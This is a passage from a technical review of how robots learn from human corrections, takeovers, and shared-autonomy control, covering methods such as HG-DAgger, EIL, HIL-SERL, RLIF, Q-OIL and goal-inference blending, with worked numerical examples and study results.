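Copying the initial 10 demonstrations alone gave success rates of 20% to 78%, so approval added little. Chisari and colleagues attribute this partly to small timing errors, which let bad movements into the data. But this program can only repeat what the robot already does, while TAMER and MacGlashan's COACH also use disapproval to push the agent away from an action. The result is therefore weak evidence about those two methods.

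The gap between HG-DAgger and IWR suggests that the stretches where people did nothing are worth learning from. CEILing's lead over IWR is smaller, and often less than the spread between participants. The lead still makes sense, because people couldn't always rescue the arm. Sometimes the robot had already knocked an object out of reach or twisted its gripper into an awkward position. All the participants said the "bad" button helped in such cases, and those who trained worse policies pressed it more.

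With CEILing, people corrected between 14% and 21% of the robot's steps. Those who corrected more didn't get better policies, and Chisari and colleagues conclude that the quality of the feedback mattered more than the amount.

### A push on the arm

Someone working beside a robot arm can also correct it by pushing it. Many robots treat a push as a disturbance. They give way and then return to the planned path, so the person has to push again next time. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that the robot instead treat the push as evidence of what the person wants.

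The robot plans by giving each possible path a penalty, a weighted sum of features such as closeness to a laptop or height above the table. If a person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot compares the features of the corrected path with those of the original, raises the weight on closeness to the laptop, and plans a new path with the new weights. The response lag can be very short because the robot replans during the same movement.

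*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a later paper from the same group, describes a user study of this kind with a seven-jointed arm. Participants had to get a specified behaviour with as little pushing as possible, from one robot that learned from their pushes and another that returned to its original plan. In the 2017 study, people got better performance for less effort from the robot that learned. This is the comparison that matters for controllability, since it includes the person's effort. But the other robot couldn't learn at all, so the result doesn't show that pushing is better than other kinds of correction.

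A single push is often ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop may also take it further from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. A robot that adjusts the weight of every feature could learn three preferences that the person doesn't have. They report that Bajcsy's group reduced this unintended learning in 2018 by updating only the weight of the feature that had changed most. However, a person who wants two things changed then has to push twice. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that instead interprets several pushes together.

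Ngui and colleagues suggest moving the laptop instead of correcting the robot's motion. The person replays the same motion and rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable, so only the objects can explain why it became acceptable. In a simulation with a cup next to the laptop, none of their models could identify the laptop as the relevant object from robot movements alone, but one could when they moved the laptop. They generated the examples themselves and have not yet tested how other people would use the method.

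### When the person does nothing

HG-DAgger discards data from when the person is only watching, but Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), first published in 2020, uses it. The car's behaviour was presumably good enough while the driver let it carry on, and bad in the last few moments before a takeover. According to Zhu and colleagues, EIL learns a cost function from these two groups of states and trains the policy both to copy the driver's actions and to avoid high-cost states.

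EIL gives the learner far more data than HG-DAgger for the same human effort. If a driver is in control for one minute in ten, HG-DAgger learns from that minute, while EIL learns from all ten. But EIL depends on identifying which moments the driver was objecting to. It also treats a lack of intervention as approval, which is wrong if the driver wasn't paying attention.

Other evidence also suggests that the timing of a takeover is informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm. One model assumed that the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until they stepped in. Another assumed only that the person's corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned. In the initial comparisons, the first model predicted the time left before a correction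 with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the second. The second more accurately predicted where the person wanted the object to go. The timing of a correction and the correction itself therefore seem to carry different information. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used either model to improve a robot's behaviour.

### A driver who steps in late

Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger. Zhu and colleagues study what happens when people step in late anyway. They assume that the driver keeps a rough total of the car's recent errors and takes over when

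c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ > α

where each c is the cost the driver sees in one recent step, and α is the driver's tolerance threshold. A distracted or trusting driver has a high α.

Suppose a car drifts towards the edge of the road and adds 0.1 to its total error at every step. The driver takes over when the total exceeds α, which happens at step 11 if α = 1 and at step 26 if α = 2.5. HG-DAgger records only what the driver does after taking over, so with α = 2.5 the data contain no example of how to correct the car between steps 11 and 25. A policy trained on these data may drift to the edge again on the next run.

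The late takeover can mislead EIL more seriously. If EIL counts the last 5 steps before the takeover as bad and everything earlier as good, it learns to treat the first 21 steps of drifting as good. If it counts the last 30 steps as bad, it also penalises any good driving before the drift began. Zhu and colleagues tried both and got poor results, so in their comparison they left most of the 30 steps unlabelled.

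In Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the driver rates how late each takeover was on a four-level scale, from 1 for a takeover after a minor mistake to 4 for one too late to prevent a crash. The program treats these ratings as values of the threshold α and uses them to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that made a driver with a threshold of 3 take over must have a cost above 3, so it was worse than a stretch that a driver with a threshold of 2 let pass, which must have a cost of 2 or less. This shows which stretch was worse but not which step was to blame. The program learns a cost for each step that fits many such comparisons.

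Besides using these comparisons, the program adds random errors to the driver's own actions and learns a cost equal to the size of the error. Without this step, the policy failed in 99% of runs on a simulated highway. The final policy copies the driver's actions where they exist and keeps the learned cost low elsewhere.

Human experts supervised the car in three simulated driving tasks, though Zhu and colleagues don't say how many experts took part. The table gives the share of test runs that ended with the car crashed, off the road, or on the wrong side of it.

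| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

LfDI's advantage is large on the highway, where it also travelled nearly twice as far as HG-DAgger. The highway had the most takeovers to learn from, over 2,200. At the intersection, the difference is about the size of the standard deviation, so it could be due to chance. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised, with every crash labelled 4. Without these runs, it failed on the highway 50% of the time, still far less often than HG-DAgger.

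The drivers' answers about their own lateness helped the program. The researchers had given each driver a target threshold for each run, and when the program used this target instead of the driver's answer, failures on the highway rose from 34% to 58%. Some of the delay was staged because of these targets, although the drivers were often late without trying to be.

In the simulated humanoid test, a program performed the takeovers instead of a person. After 150 late takeovers, LfDI earned an average reward of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger.

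### Trust or higher expectations

Zhu and colleagues raised the target threshold as the policy improved, assuming that people trust a better robot more and watch it less closely. If they do, their tolerance changes during the session. A driver might correct a one-metre drift in the first ten minutes and let the same drift pass later. EIL would treat the later silence as approval of the drift. But the experiment assumed this trend and didn't test whether it happens.

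In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how a robot's competence affects the people correcting it. Sixty participants watched a robot arm try to put coloured shapes into matching holes and could pull the arm to the right place at any time. For half of them, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts without correction, and for the other half in only 25%. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script.

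People corrected the competent robot sooner and missed fewer of its failures. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust the competent robot. People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the incompetent one's. They also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the competent robot's successful attempts, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent robot. When the arm moved directly to its target, people corrected the competent robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.3. The difference was similar when the arm exaggerated its movements to make the target obvious, but was not statistically significant when its movements were misleading.

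Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard than an incompetent one. This fits the virtual-dog experiment, in which people tended to reward a step from a "bad" dog and punish the same step from a better one. People may therefore become stricter as a robot improves, the reverse of the drift that Zhu and colleagues simulated.

The study doesn't directly test drift, because each participant saw a robot whose competence never changed. Participants missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so there was no sign of growing inattention. But a session of 64 attempts may be too short for complacency to set in. The timing result is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated repeated corrections by the same person as independent.

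The figures also show how reliably a person's silence indicates that the robot is succeeding. The incompetent robot would have failed 48 times without intervention. People didn't intervene in about 5 of these failures and nearly all of its 16 successes, so about a quarter of the attempts they left alone were failures. For the competent robot, the share was about 1%. The paper reports 4% for the incompetent robot and 7% for the competent one, which don't fit its other figures, and it advises researchers who develop learning algorithms to trust silence less when the robot is competent. If the calculation above is right, a method like EIL should instead give silence little weight while the robot is clumsy and more as it improves.

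## Robots that combine human takeovers with reinforcement learning

A robot that only copies human takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, cannot discover better moves than the person's. Reinforcement learning makes this possible, but on a difficult task the robot may practise for a very long time before it earns any reward. Several groups therefore let a person take over while the robot learns from reward. The takeovers bring the robot to situations close to success, where trial and error can then improve on what the person did.

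### How HIL-SERL uses a takeover

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a training system for robot arms that several later projects build on. Before training, an operator records data from which a network learns to recognise when the task is finished. This network supplies the reward, which is positive on completion and zero at every other step. The operator also demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the program saves the demonstrations.

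The policy then takes control of the arm, and the program saves what happens in a second store. The operator can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions, and then hand back control. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), HIL-SERL puts these corrections in both stores.

Meanwhile, a separate process trains the policy on batches drawn equally from the two stores. If the demonstration store holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 30,000, each demonstration step is ten times as likely to be drawn as a step from the other store. A few minutes of human control therefore keep influencing training as the robot gathers more of its own experience.

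Training is *off-policy*, meaning that the program can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. Much as in Q-learning, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) for each recorded step towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the task reward and a′ is the action the current policy would take in the next state, instead of the one with the highest estimate. It then adjusts the policy to favour actions with high estimates, while keeping some randomness.

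HG-DAgger trains the policy to repeat the person's action, while HIL-SERL only learns what the action led to. If an operator gets a peg into its hole by a clumsy route, the route earns credit because it ended in success, but the policy can still find a shorter one. Discounting encourages shorter routes. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, finishing in 50 steps is worth 0.61 at the start, compared with 0.37 for finishing in 100.

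The arms learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, flip an object in a pan, pass objects to each other, and assemble a computer motherboard, an IKEA shelf, a car dashboard and a timing belt. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, they succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. Luo and colleagues say the corrections were crucial on the harder tasks. Their earlier system, SERL, used demonstrations but not corrections, and handled only simpler tasks.

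A takeover moves the arm immediately, but the policy changes only periodically, when the training process sends a new version. The operator also can't change the goal by taking over. Suppose the ball robot learns this way and its operator now wants it to stop half a metre short of the ball. The reward still comes only from touching the ball, so the operator's new actions earn nothing, and the robot will go back to touching the ball.

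Other groups have had mixed results with HIL-SERL. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline, and the arm succeeded in 98% of attempts at pressing a bell but only 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving a bag of sand. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two longer tasks with fewer than 100 practice episodes each. The robot never succeeded at either, and the operator had to control it more than 90% of the time. Both groups were promoting their own systems, and Zhao's group acknowledge that a policy trained from scratch needs far more practice.

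### The takeover as a penalty

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use no task reward in *RLIF*, an earlier method. They give the robot −1 for the last step before each takeover and 0 for every other step, then run much the same learning algorithm as HIL-SERL. They argue that people are better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it well. For example, a car that copies a driver's last-second braking learns to brake in emergencies but not to avoid them.

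The penalty spreads back to earlier steps through the Q estimates. With γ = 0.9, an action that makes a takeover certain ten steps later is worth about −0.35. A late takeover can therefore lower the estimated value of the drifting that led to it, whereas HG-DAgger leaves that drifting out of its data. If the policy later learns to recover from the drift by itself, the penalty no longer follows and the estimate rises again.

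RLIF gives the trainer more control over the goal than HIL-SERL does. To make the ball robot stop half a metre short, the trainer only has to take over whenever it gets closer than that. But the robot learns to avoid takeovers, which may not be the same as doing the task. If it stands still and the trainer tolerates that, it earns 0, the best possible score. A nervous trainer who takes over needlessly also penalises good behaviour.

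In simulations with programs as trainers, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, and its lead grew as the trainers got worse. The main simulated trainer usually took over when the robot's action was worse than the trainer's own by more than a set margin. It evaluated one action at a time, which people may not do. Luo and colleagues also had a person train a real robot arm.

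### When people take over, and how well

For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people who already knew how to operate robots. Each person supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates, Q* and V*. V* rises as the arm gets closer to finishing the task.

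If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have looked unusually poor at the moments when people took over. They were hardly different from its actions at other times. But the arm's recent progress,

V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ)

which compares the current state with the one k steps earlier, was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. For example, an arm that hovers beside a can may never make a terrible move, but after a few seconds anyone can see that it is getting nowhere.

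The study's protocol had people take over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers gave participants that rule, the finding partly shows that participants followed it. Slow reactions could produce the same pattern. Someone who notices a bad action and takes a second to respond will take over when the robot's latest action looks harmless and its recent progress looks poor.

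The corrections were not very good. The researchers scored each one by dividing the number of steps to the goal after the person's action by the number after the best action, so a score of 1 is perfect and 2 means the task will take twice as long as necessary. Takeovers averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for demonstrations. About 83% of takeovers made slower progress than an expert would have, and 30% left the arm further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

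People have to start a takeover from wherever the robot got stuck, which may explain why they did worse than in demonstrations. But the scores also depend on the reference policy. If that policy rarely used a certain grasp, its estimates for it may be too low, and a sensible correction with that grasp would look worse than it is.

People also often favoured a different solution from the one the robot settled on. A person might grasp an object from the left while the finished policy grasped it from the right, and both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers rated the finished policy's actions at least as highly as the person's. Copying the person can be harmful here, because a policy that averages the two approaches may drive the gripper straight into the object. To the trainer, though, the robot has ignored their preference. If grasping from the left matters for a reason the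 reward leaves out, the trainer has lost control even when the task succeeds.

### Simulating a person who waits for progress

Teegavarapu's group turned the timing result into a simulated trainer. It takes over with probability

α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

where δ is the smallest amount of progress it regards as normal. The researchers set α and β from how often people had taken over, then tried values of k from 1 to 32 and a range of values for δ, and kept the pair that best predicted the human takeovers.

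On held-out test data, 17.5% of the steps the progress model flagged were real takeovers, and it caught 61% of the real ones. The corresponding figures were 11% and 45% for a model based on single bad actions, and 8% for both measures when guessing randomly at the human rate. The progress model is clearly better, but it still predicts poorly whether a person will take over at any particular moment. These figures imply that it flagged about three and a half times as many steps as people did.

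The researchers cared more about whether tests with a simulated trainer would identify the algorithm that works best with human trainers. Four people trained six algorithms on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. The progress model produced the same ranking. The model based on single bad actions overestimated HG-DAgger, and random takeovers overestimated HIL-SERL.

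Two rankings of six algorithms would match perfectly by chance only once in 720 times if every order were equally likely. But three of the six were Q-OIL and two versions of it with parts removed. The researchers had also tuned the simulated trainer on human data from the same kind of task. A test with new tasks and unrelated algorithms would give stronger evidence of whether the simulated trainer can stand in for people.

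### Rewarding the rescue without rewarding the mistake

Q-OIL, the group's own algorithm, treats a takeover as a suggestion about where to look for a solution. It keeps the task reward and adds a small bonus for every step under human control. This raises the estimated value of what the person did, so the policy tries similar actions and can drop them if they don't work.

The bonus is risky because it spreads backwards, as RLIF's penalty is meant to. Suppose the arm jams a peg against the rim of a hole, and the person takes over for ten steps. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, the ten bonuses are worth 0.96 at the start of the takeover, nearly as much as a reward of 1 for finishing the task. Once the policy has begun to favour the person's actions, an ordinary critic predicts these bonuses after every jam, which adds 0.95 to the value of the step that jammed the peg. The arm would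 then learn to get stuck, much as the dog in the garden learned to walk in circles for praise.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic never sees the bonus and moves its estimates towards

r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic:

r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic. When the person moves the peg, that action gets a bonus of 0.1. The robot gains nothing by jamming the peg one step earlier, because that step gets no bonus and the task critic's estimate of what follows doesn't include one either.

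In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, with a program giving imperfect help, the bonus inflated the value of every square the single-critic agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal. On the simulated arm, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version failed when the bonus was large.

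Teegavarapu's group point out that the bonus matters less as takeovers become rare, because the program draws stored steps at random and a smaller share of them carry the bonus. The bonus's influence fades more slowly than the takeovers do. If a person controls 800 of the first 2,000 steps and none after that, a tenth of the stored steps still carry the bonus after 8,000 steps in total.

With the four human trainers, Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest takeovers, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. One person then trained a real arm on three tasks. Q-OIL had a 10% to 50% higher success rate than the other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort.

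In two other tasks, the researchers used Q-OIL to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for the same method without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 attempts with the bonus and 3 of 10 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

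### Learning from uneven corrections

Poor corrections are an even bigger problem on a humanoid robot, where the operator has to match the robot's whole body before taking over. In *ROVE* (2026), a system from XPENG Robotics, the operator wears a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset. Even skilled operators spend the first part of a takeover hesitating, pulling back a hand or getting used to the robot's posture. A policy trained with HG-DAgger to imitate all of this also hesitated, and did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations.

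ROVE gives the robot a reward of −1 for each step and −500 for a failure. It also applies the −500 penalty when a human has to take over, but places it at the end of the operator's initial fumbling. Suppose the operator fumbles for 60 steps and then needs 200 steps to finish. With no discounting, the start of the fumbling has a value of about −760 and the start of the recovery about −200. If ROVE placed the penalty at the moment of takeover, the start of the fumbling would have a value of about −260, almost as high as the recovery's.

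ROVE's critic also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. If half of the attempts from some position are worth −100 and the other half −600, an ordinary average is −350, but counting better-than-expected outcomes nine times as much raises the estimate to −150. The critic thus estimates what a good recovery can achieve from that position, and the program uses this estimate to mark which actions the policy should favour. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. The policy changes only between rounds, so the operator waits much longer than with HIL-SERL to see the effect of a correction.

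BEE, the system from Zhao's group, looks for consistency within each correction. A vision-language-action model proposes a movement, and a small network learns how a person would correct it. On a phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections was about three times as large in the arm's most variable joint as in its most consistent one. BEE therefore measures the distance between the robot's action and the predicted correction as

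[(a₁ − h₁)² / σ₁² + … + (aₙ − hₙ)² / σₙ²] / n

where a is the robot's action in each dimension, h the predicted correction and σ the predicted spread. With spreads of 1 and 3, the robot can depart three times as far from the person in the second joint for the same penalty. It stays close to the person where corrections agree and follows the task reward more freely where they don't.

This assumes that people vary most where the exact movement matters least. They may also vary because a joint is hard to control, even if they care about how it moves. The method still worked well in Zhao's tests. The success rate rose from 90% to 100% for charging a phone, from 0% to 85% for hanging up a snack packet, and from 37% to 90% for aligning a cloth. People controlled the robot for 12%, 17% and 65% of the training steps respectively.

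OHP-RL, from Mo's group, treats each takeover as a comparison. The program saves both the person's action and the action the robot was about to take, and adjusts the policy to reduce

β × (distance to the person's action − distance to the robot's rejected action)

The weight β depends on the state. During takeovers, the program trains it towards 1 / (1 + e^−A), where A is the estimated value of the person's action minus the estimated value of the current policy's action. If the two values are equal, the target is 0.5. If values lie between 0 and 1, the target can't go below about 0.27, so the person's action keeps some weight even when the critic's estimate is higher for the robot's action.

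This lets the operator use takeovers to teach the robot *how* to do a task. In the bell task, the reward was the same for any successful press, but the operator wanted the arm to come down from above. The researchers show a policy trained with the comparisons moving the arm this way, while one trained without them tended to slide it in sideways. They also tested vague corrections on the sandbag task by having people move the arm to a safe area instead of back towards the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while a rival method that partly imitates the corrections fell from 66% to 30%.

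### Whether fewer takeovers mean more control

The papers on Q-OIL, BEE and OHP-RL report the share of training in which a person controlled the robot, and treat a low share as a success. In OHP-RL's training runs on the bell task, for example, the share fell steadily as the arm became more reliable. A falling share reflects better control when the robot needs less help because it has learned what the person wants, but the share can also fall for other reasons.

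*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates the takeovers. Its program estimates how close the robot arm is to finishing and adds up any recent shortfall in progress. If progress stalls for long enough, the program searches a memory of past takeovers for a similar situation, picks a good state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the arm towards it. People in the Q-OIL study behaved similarly.

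Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, a reported 57% reduction. Success rose by 7 percentage points, from 81% to 88%, which is reported as an 8.6% improvement. With 20 test attempts per task, this increase could be due to chance.

*UniIntervene++*, from the same group, uses a scheduler to choose between the learned policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that plans movements from the positions of the objects. People controlled only 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL. But the learned policy still had assistance for 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the controller and the planning program. Without the planning program, the robot's success rate on the two tasks tested fell to zero, so part of the human work had moved from steering the arm to building these programs.

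The takeover rate also depends on the people and the setup. Both papers report tests of HIL-SERL on three shared tasks, using the same model of robot arm.

| Task | Success, Deng and colleagues | Steps under human control | Success, Lin and colleagues | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube insertion | 60% | 30.2% | 85% | 39.7% |
| Whiteboard wiping | 85% | 30.5% | 85% | 63.1% |
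| Towel folding | 85% | 49.8% | 75% | 76.6% |

On the whiteboard task, the same method reached the same success rate with twice as much human control. Different operators or training lengths might explain the difference. But UniIntervene's takeover rates on the tube and whiteboard tasks are identical in both papers, so Lin and colleagues may have compared new measurements of HIL-SERL with old ones of UniIntervene.

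A low takeover rate can even accompany a policy that is getting worse. In one of Zhao's tests, people took control for 7.8% of steps when the robot was trained with DAgger, compared with 12.2% for BEE. Yet the DAgger robot's success rate fell from 90% before training to 63%. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two takeover rates aren't directly comparable.

The measured drop in human effort depends on whether takeovers are counted or timed. In Q-OIL's backpack task, the number of takeovers fell from 36 to 17 (53%), but the share of steps under human control fell only from 25.2% to 18.1% (28%). If the two runs were equally long, the average takeover was about 50% longer in the run with fewer takeovers. Neither figure includes the time people spend watching the robot. With *UniIntervene++*, a person still has to be ready to override the robot in an emergency, and someone who almost never takes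 over may find it harder to stay alert.

Testing the robot without help and separately recording how long people spent supervising it would be more informative. *UniIntervene++* does part of this during training. Its scheduler periodically leaves the learned policy in control and checks how far it gets. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its unaided success rate rose from zero to 88%. These results are much better evidence that the robot was learning than the low rate of human takeovers.

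Automatic takeovers also depend on how the program measures progress, which UniIntervene learns from earlier successful and failed attempts. If an operator now wants the arm to pause above the hole so they can check the alignment, the program may treat the pause as a stall and steer the arm onwards. Such a session would have few human takeovers unless the operator repeatedly took back control.

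## Shared autonomy: the person and the agent control together

Under shared autonomy, the person and the robot steer together instead of taking turns, as they do with takeovers. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) explain in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that this is useful because joysticks and similar devices are noisy and often control fewer directions of movement than the robot has. These limits make steering an arm by hand tedious and put some goals out of reach.

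Most of the methods described so far are meant to produce an agent that can eventually work by itself. Shared autonomy suits tasks in which the agent will always lack information that the person has. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the example of landing a drone. People find drones hard to fly, but the drone's software can't determine which landing place suits what the person wants to do next. The person therefore keeps steering after training ends, and can choose a different goal each time without retraining the agent.

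### Blending two commands

In blending, the controller executes a weighted mix of the two actions:

executed action = (1 − w) × person's action + w × robot's action

The robot's share, w, ranges from 0 (no help) to 1 (full autonomy). Choosing w is the *arbitration* problem, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) set out in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*. Researchers still often start from a linear mix like this one, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025).

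In the earlier example, the ball robot chose 10 degrees right and the person chose 30 degrees left. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the robot's turn from 10 degrees left to 2 degrees right, even though the person is steering hard to the left.

A common approach is to give the robot more control when it is more confident about what the person wants. In the blending system that Javdani and colleagues tested, confidence depends on the distance d to the nearest target:

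confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Confidence is zero beyond the distance D. Suppose D is 40 cm, w equals the confidence, and the person wants a cup that stands behind a block. When the hand passes 10 cm from the block, the robot has three quarters of the control and uses it to steer towards the block. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that people often lose control authority when the robot is confident. It also notes that a setting that is neither too timid nor too aggressive is hard to find, because the robot's estimate of its own confidence is noisy.

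*BlenDAgger* (2026) uses blending when an operator corrects a robot that is learning by imitation. The operator's share of control increases when their command differs from the one the policy predicts, when they push harder, or when the situation is unlike the policy's training data. In the example of the cup behind the block, pushing against the robot would help the operator regain control. The program also smooths changes in the operator's share to give the operator time to react. This presumably makes the robot easier to handle, but it must also delay the operator's return to full control.

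*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the general point that blending two safe commands can also produce an unsafe path. No choice of w removes this problem. If a person steers left around a pillar and the robot steers right, an equal mix drives straight into it.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani and colleagues' method keeps a probability for every object the person might want and chooses movements that are good on average across all of them, so the robot can help before it is confident about one goal.

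The robot assumes that people move fairly efficiently towards their goal, so a push to the left is more likely from someone who wants an object on the left. Suppose the person is at first equally likely to want a cup on the left or a canteen on the right, and the push is four times as likely from someone who wants the cup. The probability that the person wants the cup then rises from 50% to 80%.

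To choose an action a, the robot looks for the lowest value of

b(cup) × Q(cup, a) + b(canteen) × Q(canteen, a)

where b is the probability of each goal. Q here is the expected remaining cost of reaching that goal, so lower is better.

For example, a cup and a canteen are both 30 cm ahead of the hand, with the cup 10 cm to the left and the canteen 10 cm to the right. Moving forward 1 cm brings the hand about 0.95 cm closer to both. Moving left 1 cm brings it about 0.3 cm closer to the cup but about 0.3 cm farther from the canteen. When the person is equally likely to want either object, moving sideways gains nothing on average, so the robot helps by moving forward. When the cup is 80% likely and the canteen 20%, moving left gains about 0.2 cm on average, so the robot also starts to move left. The full method also penalizes departures from the person's command.

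Working out the best action exactly would take too much computation, because the robot would have to consider everything the person might do later. Javdani and colleagues assume instead that the robot will know the goal at the next step. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants; they think such moves would annoy people. They also evaluate each action as if the person were about to let go and the robot had to finish the task alone.

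The probabilities depend only on the person's commands. If the robot counted its own progress towards the cup as evidence, it would move towards the cup, become more certain that the person wanted it, and then pull harder.

The method assumes that the goal stays the same for the whole attempt. Suppose the odds start even and the person pushes three times towards the cup. If each push is four times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the canteen, the odds become 64 to 1 in favour of the cup. If the person then decides to pick up the canteen, three equally clear pushes towards it only bring the odds back to even. The person can change the goal without retraining the robot, but the longer they have been steering towards one object, the harder the robot is to redirect.

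### Faster, but not better liked

Ten people who had experience with robots but not with these systems used two joysticks to guide a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person picked up every object once with goal inference and once with blending. Half used blending first, and nobody received an explanation of either system.

People grasped the objects significantly faster with goal inference than with blending (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The researchers had expected a clear preference for the faster system, but the ratings leaned toward blending. The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (goal inference). On another seven-point scale, which measured whether people would like to use each system, blending averaged 4.9 and goal inference 4.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with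 ten people.

Participants noticed that goal inference was quicker, but they felt more in control with blending. One complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own. The two systems' ratings were closer on whether the robot had done what people wanted, so some people apparently liked the result without feeling that they had produced it.

Others objected to how the robot moved. People who preferred blending often pushed against the goal-inference robot. In the example the paper plots, the user would sometimes have opposed the robot even if it had known which object they wanted, because they didn't like the way it moved toward that object. This user still finished sooner with goal inference. A robot scored only on how quickly people grasp the object can therefore do well while overriding their choice of route.

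The study doesn't show whether goal inference is generally better than blending. The goal-inference robot helped from the start of each movement, while the blending robot helped only near an object, which could explain part of the difference in speed. A blending system that helped earlier might have been faster, and perhaps less popular.

People also changed how they steered. Some who preferred goal inference let the robot do most of the steering and nudged it only when it was heading for the wrong object. One of them never used one of the three directions of movement, because the robot always supplied it. The prediction method assumes that people steer as if nobody were helping, so its predictions can be wrong when people adapt to the help. For example, if the robot drifts right and the person pushes left just to hold it steady, the program will treat the push as evidence that they want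 something on the left.

One participant disliked goal inference at first but came to prefer it slightly, and thought more practice might strengthen the preference. Three recorded attempts per system were too few to test this.

### Letting the person choose among good actions

Goal inference needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer. Reddy and colleagues wanted a method that needed neither of these, nor a model of how the vehicle moves. They call the person the pilot and the agent the copilot.

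The copilot uses deep Q-learning to estimate the value of each action from its sensor readings and the pilot's current command. If landings tend to succeed when the copilot goes left after a "left" command, it learns to give left higher values in that situation, without needing to be told that the command refers to a landing site.

The copilot doesn't simply take the action with the highest value, because people steer worse when it keeps ignoring their commands. Instead, it rules out the actions that are much worse than the best one, then executes whichever remaining action is closest to the pilot's command. An action remains available if

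Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ)(Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_max and Q_min are the highest and lowest values in that state. The tolerance τ runs from 0, where only the best action is available, to 1, where the pilot can do anything.

Suppose a spacecraft has three options. Steering left with the main engine on is worth 10, steering right with the engine on is worth 8, and steering right with the engine off is worth 3. Subtracting the lowest value from each gives 7, 5 and 0. The pilot asks to steer right with the engine off.

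With a tolerance of 0.2, an action needs at least 5.6, so only the first option remains. The craft steers left with the engine on, although the pilot commanded right with the engine off. With a tolerance of 0.4, the threshold drops to 4.2 and the second option also qualifies. That option matches the pilot's steering, so the craft goes right, with the engine on to slow its fall.

The copilot never averages two commands, so it can't steer into the pillar that way. But its safety depends on the accuracy of its value estimates. Because it measures each action's value from the worst action, one disastrous option can also make it less strict about ordinary mistakes. If the craft had a fourth option worth −90, the other three would be 100, 98 and 93 above it, and even a tolerance of 0.2 would let the pilot choose any of them.

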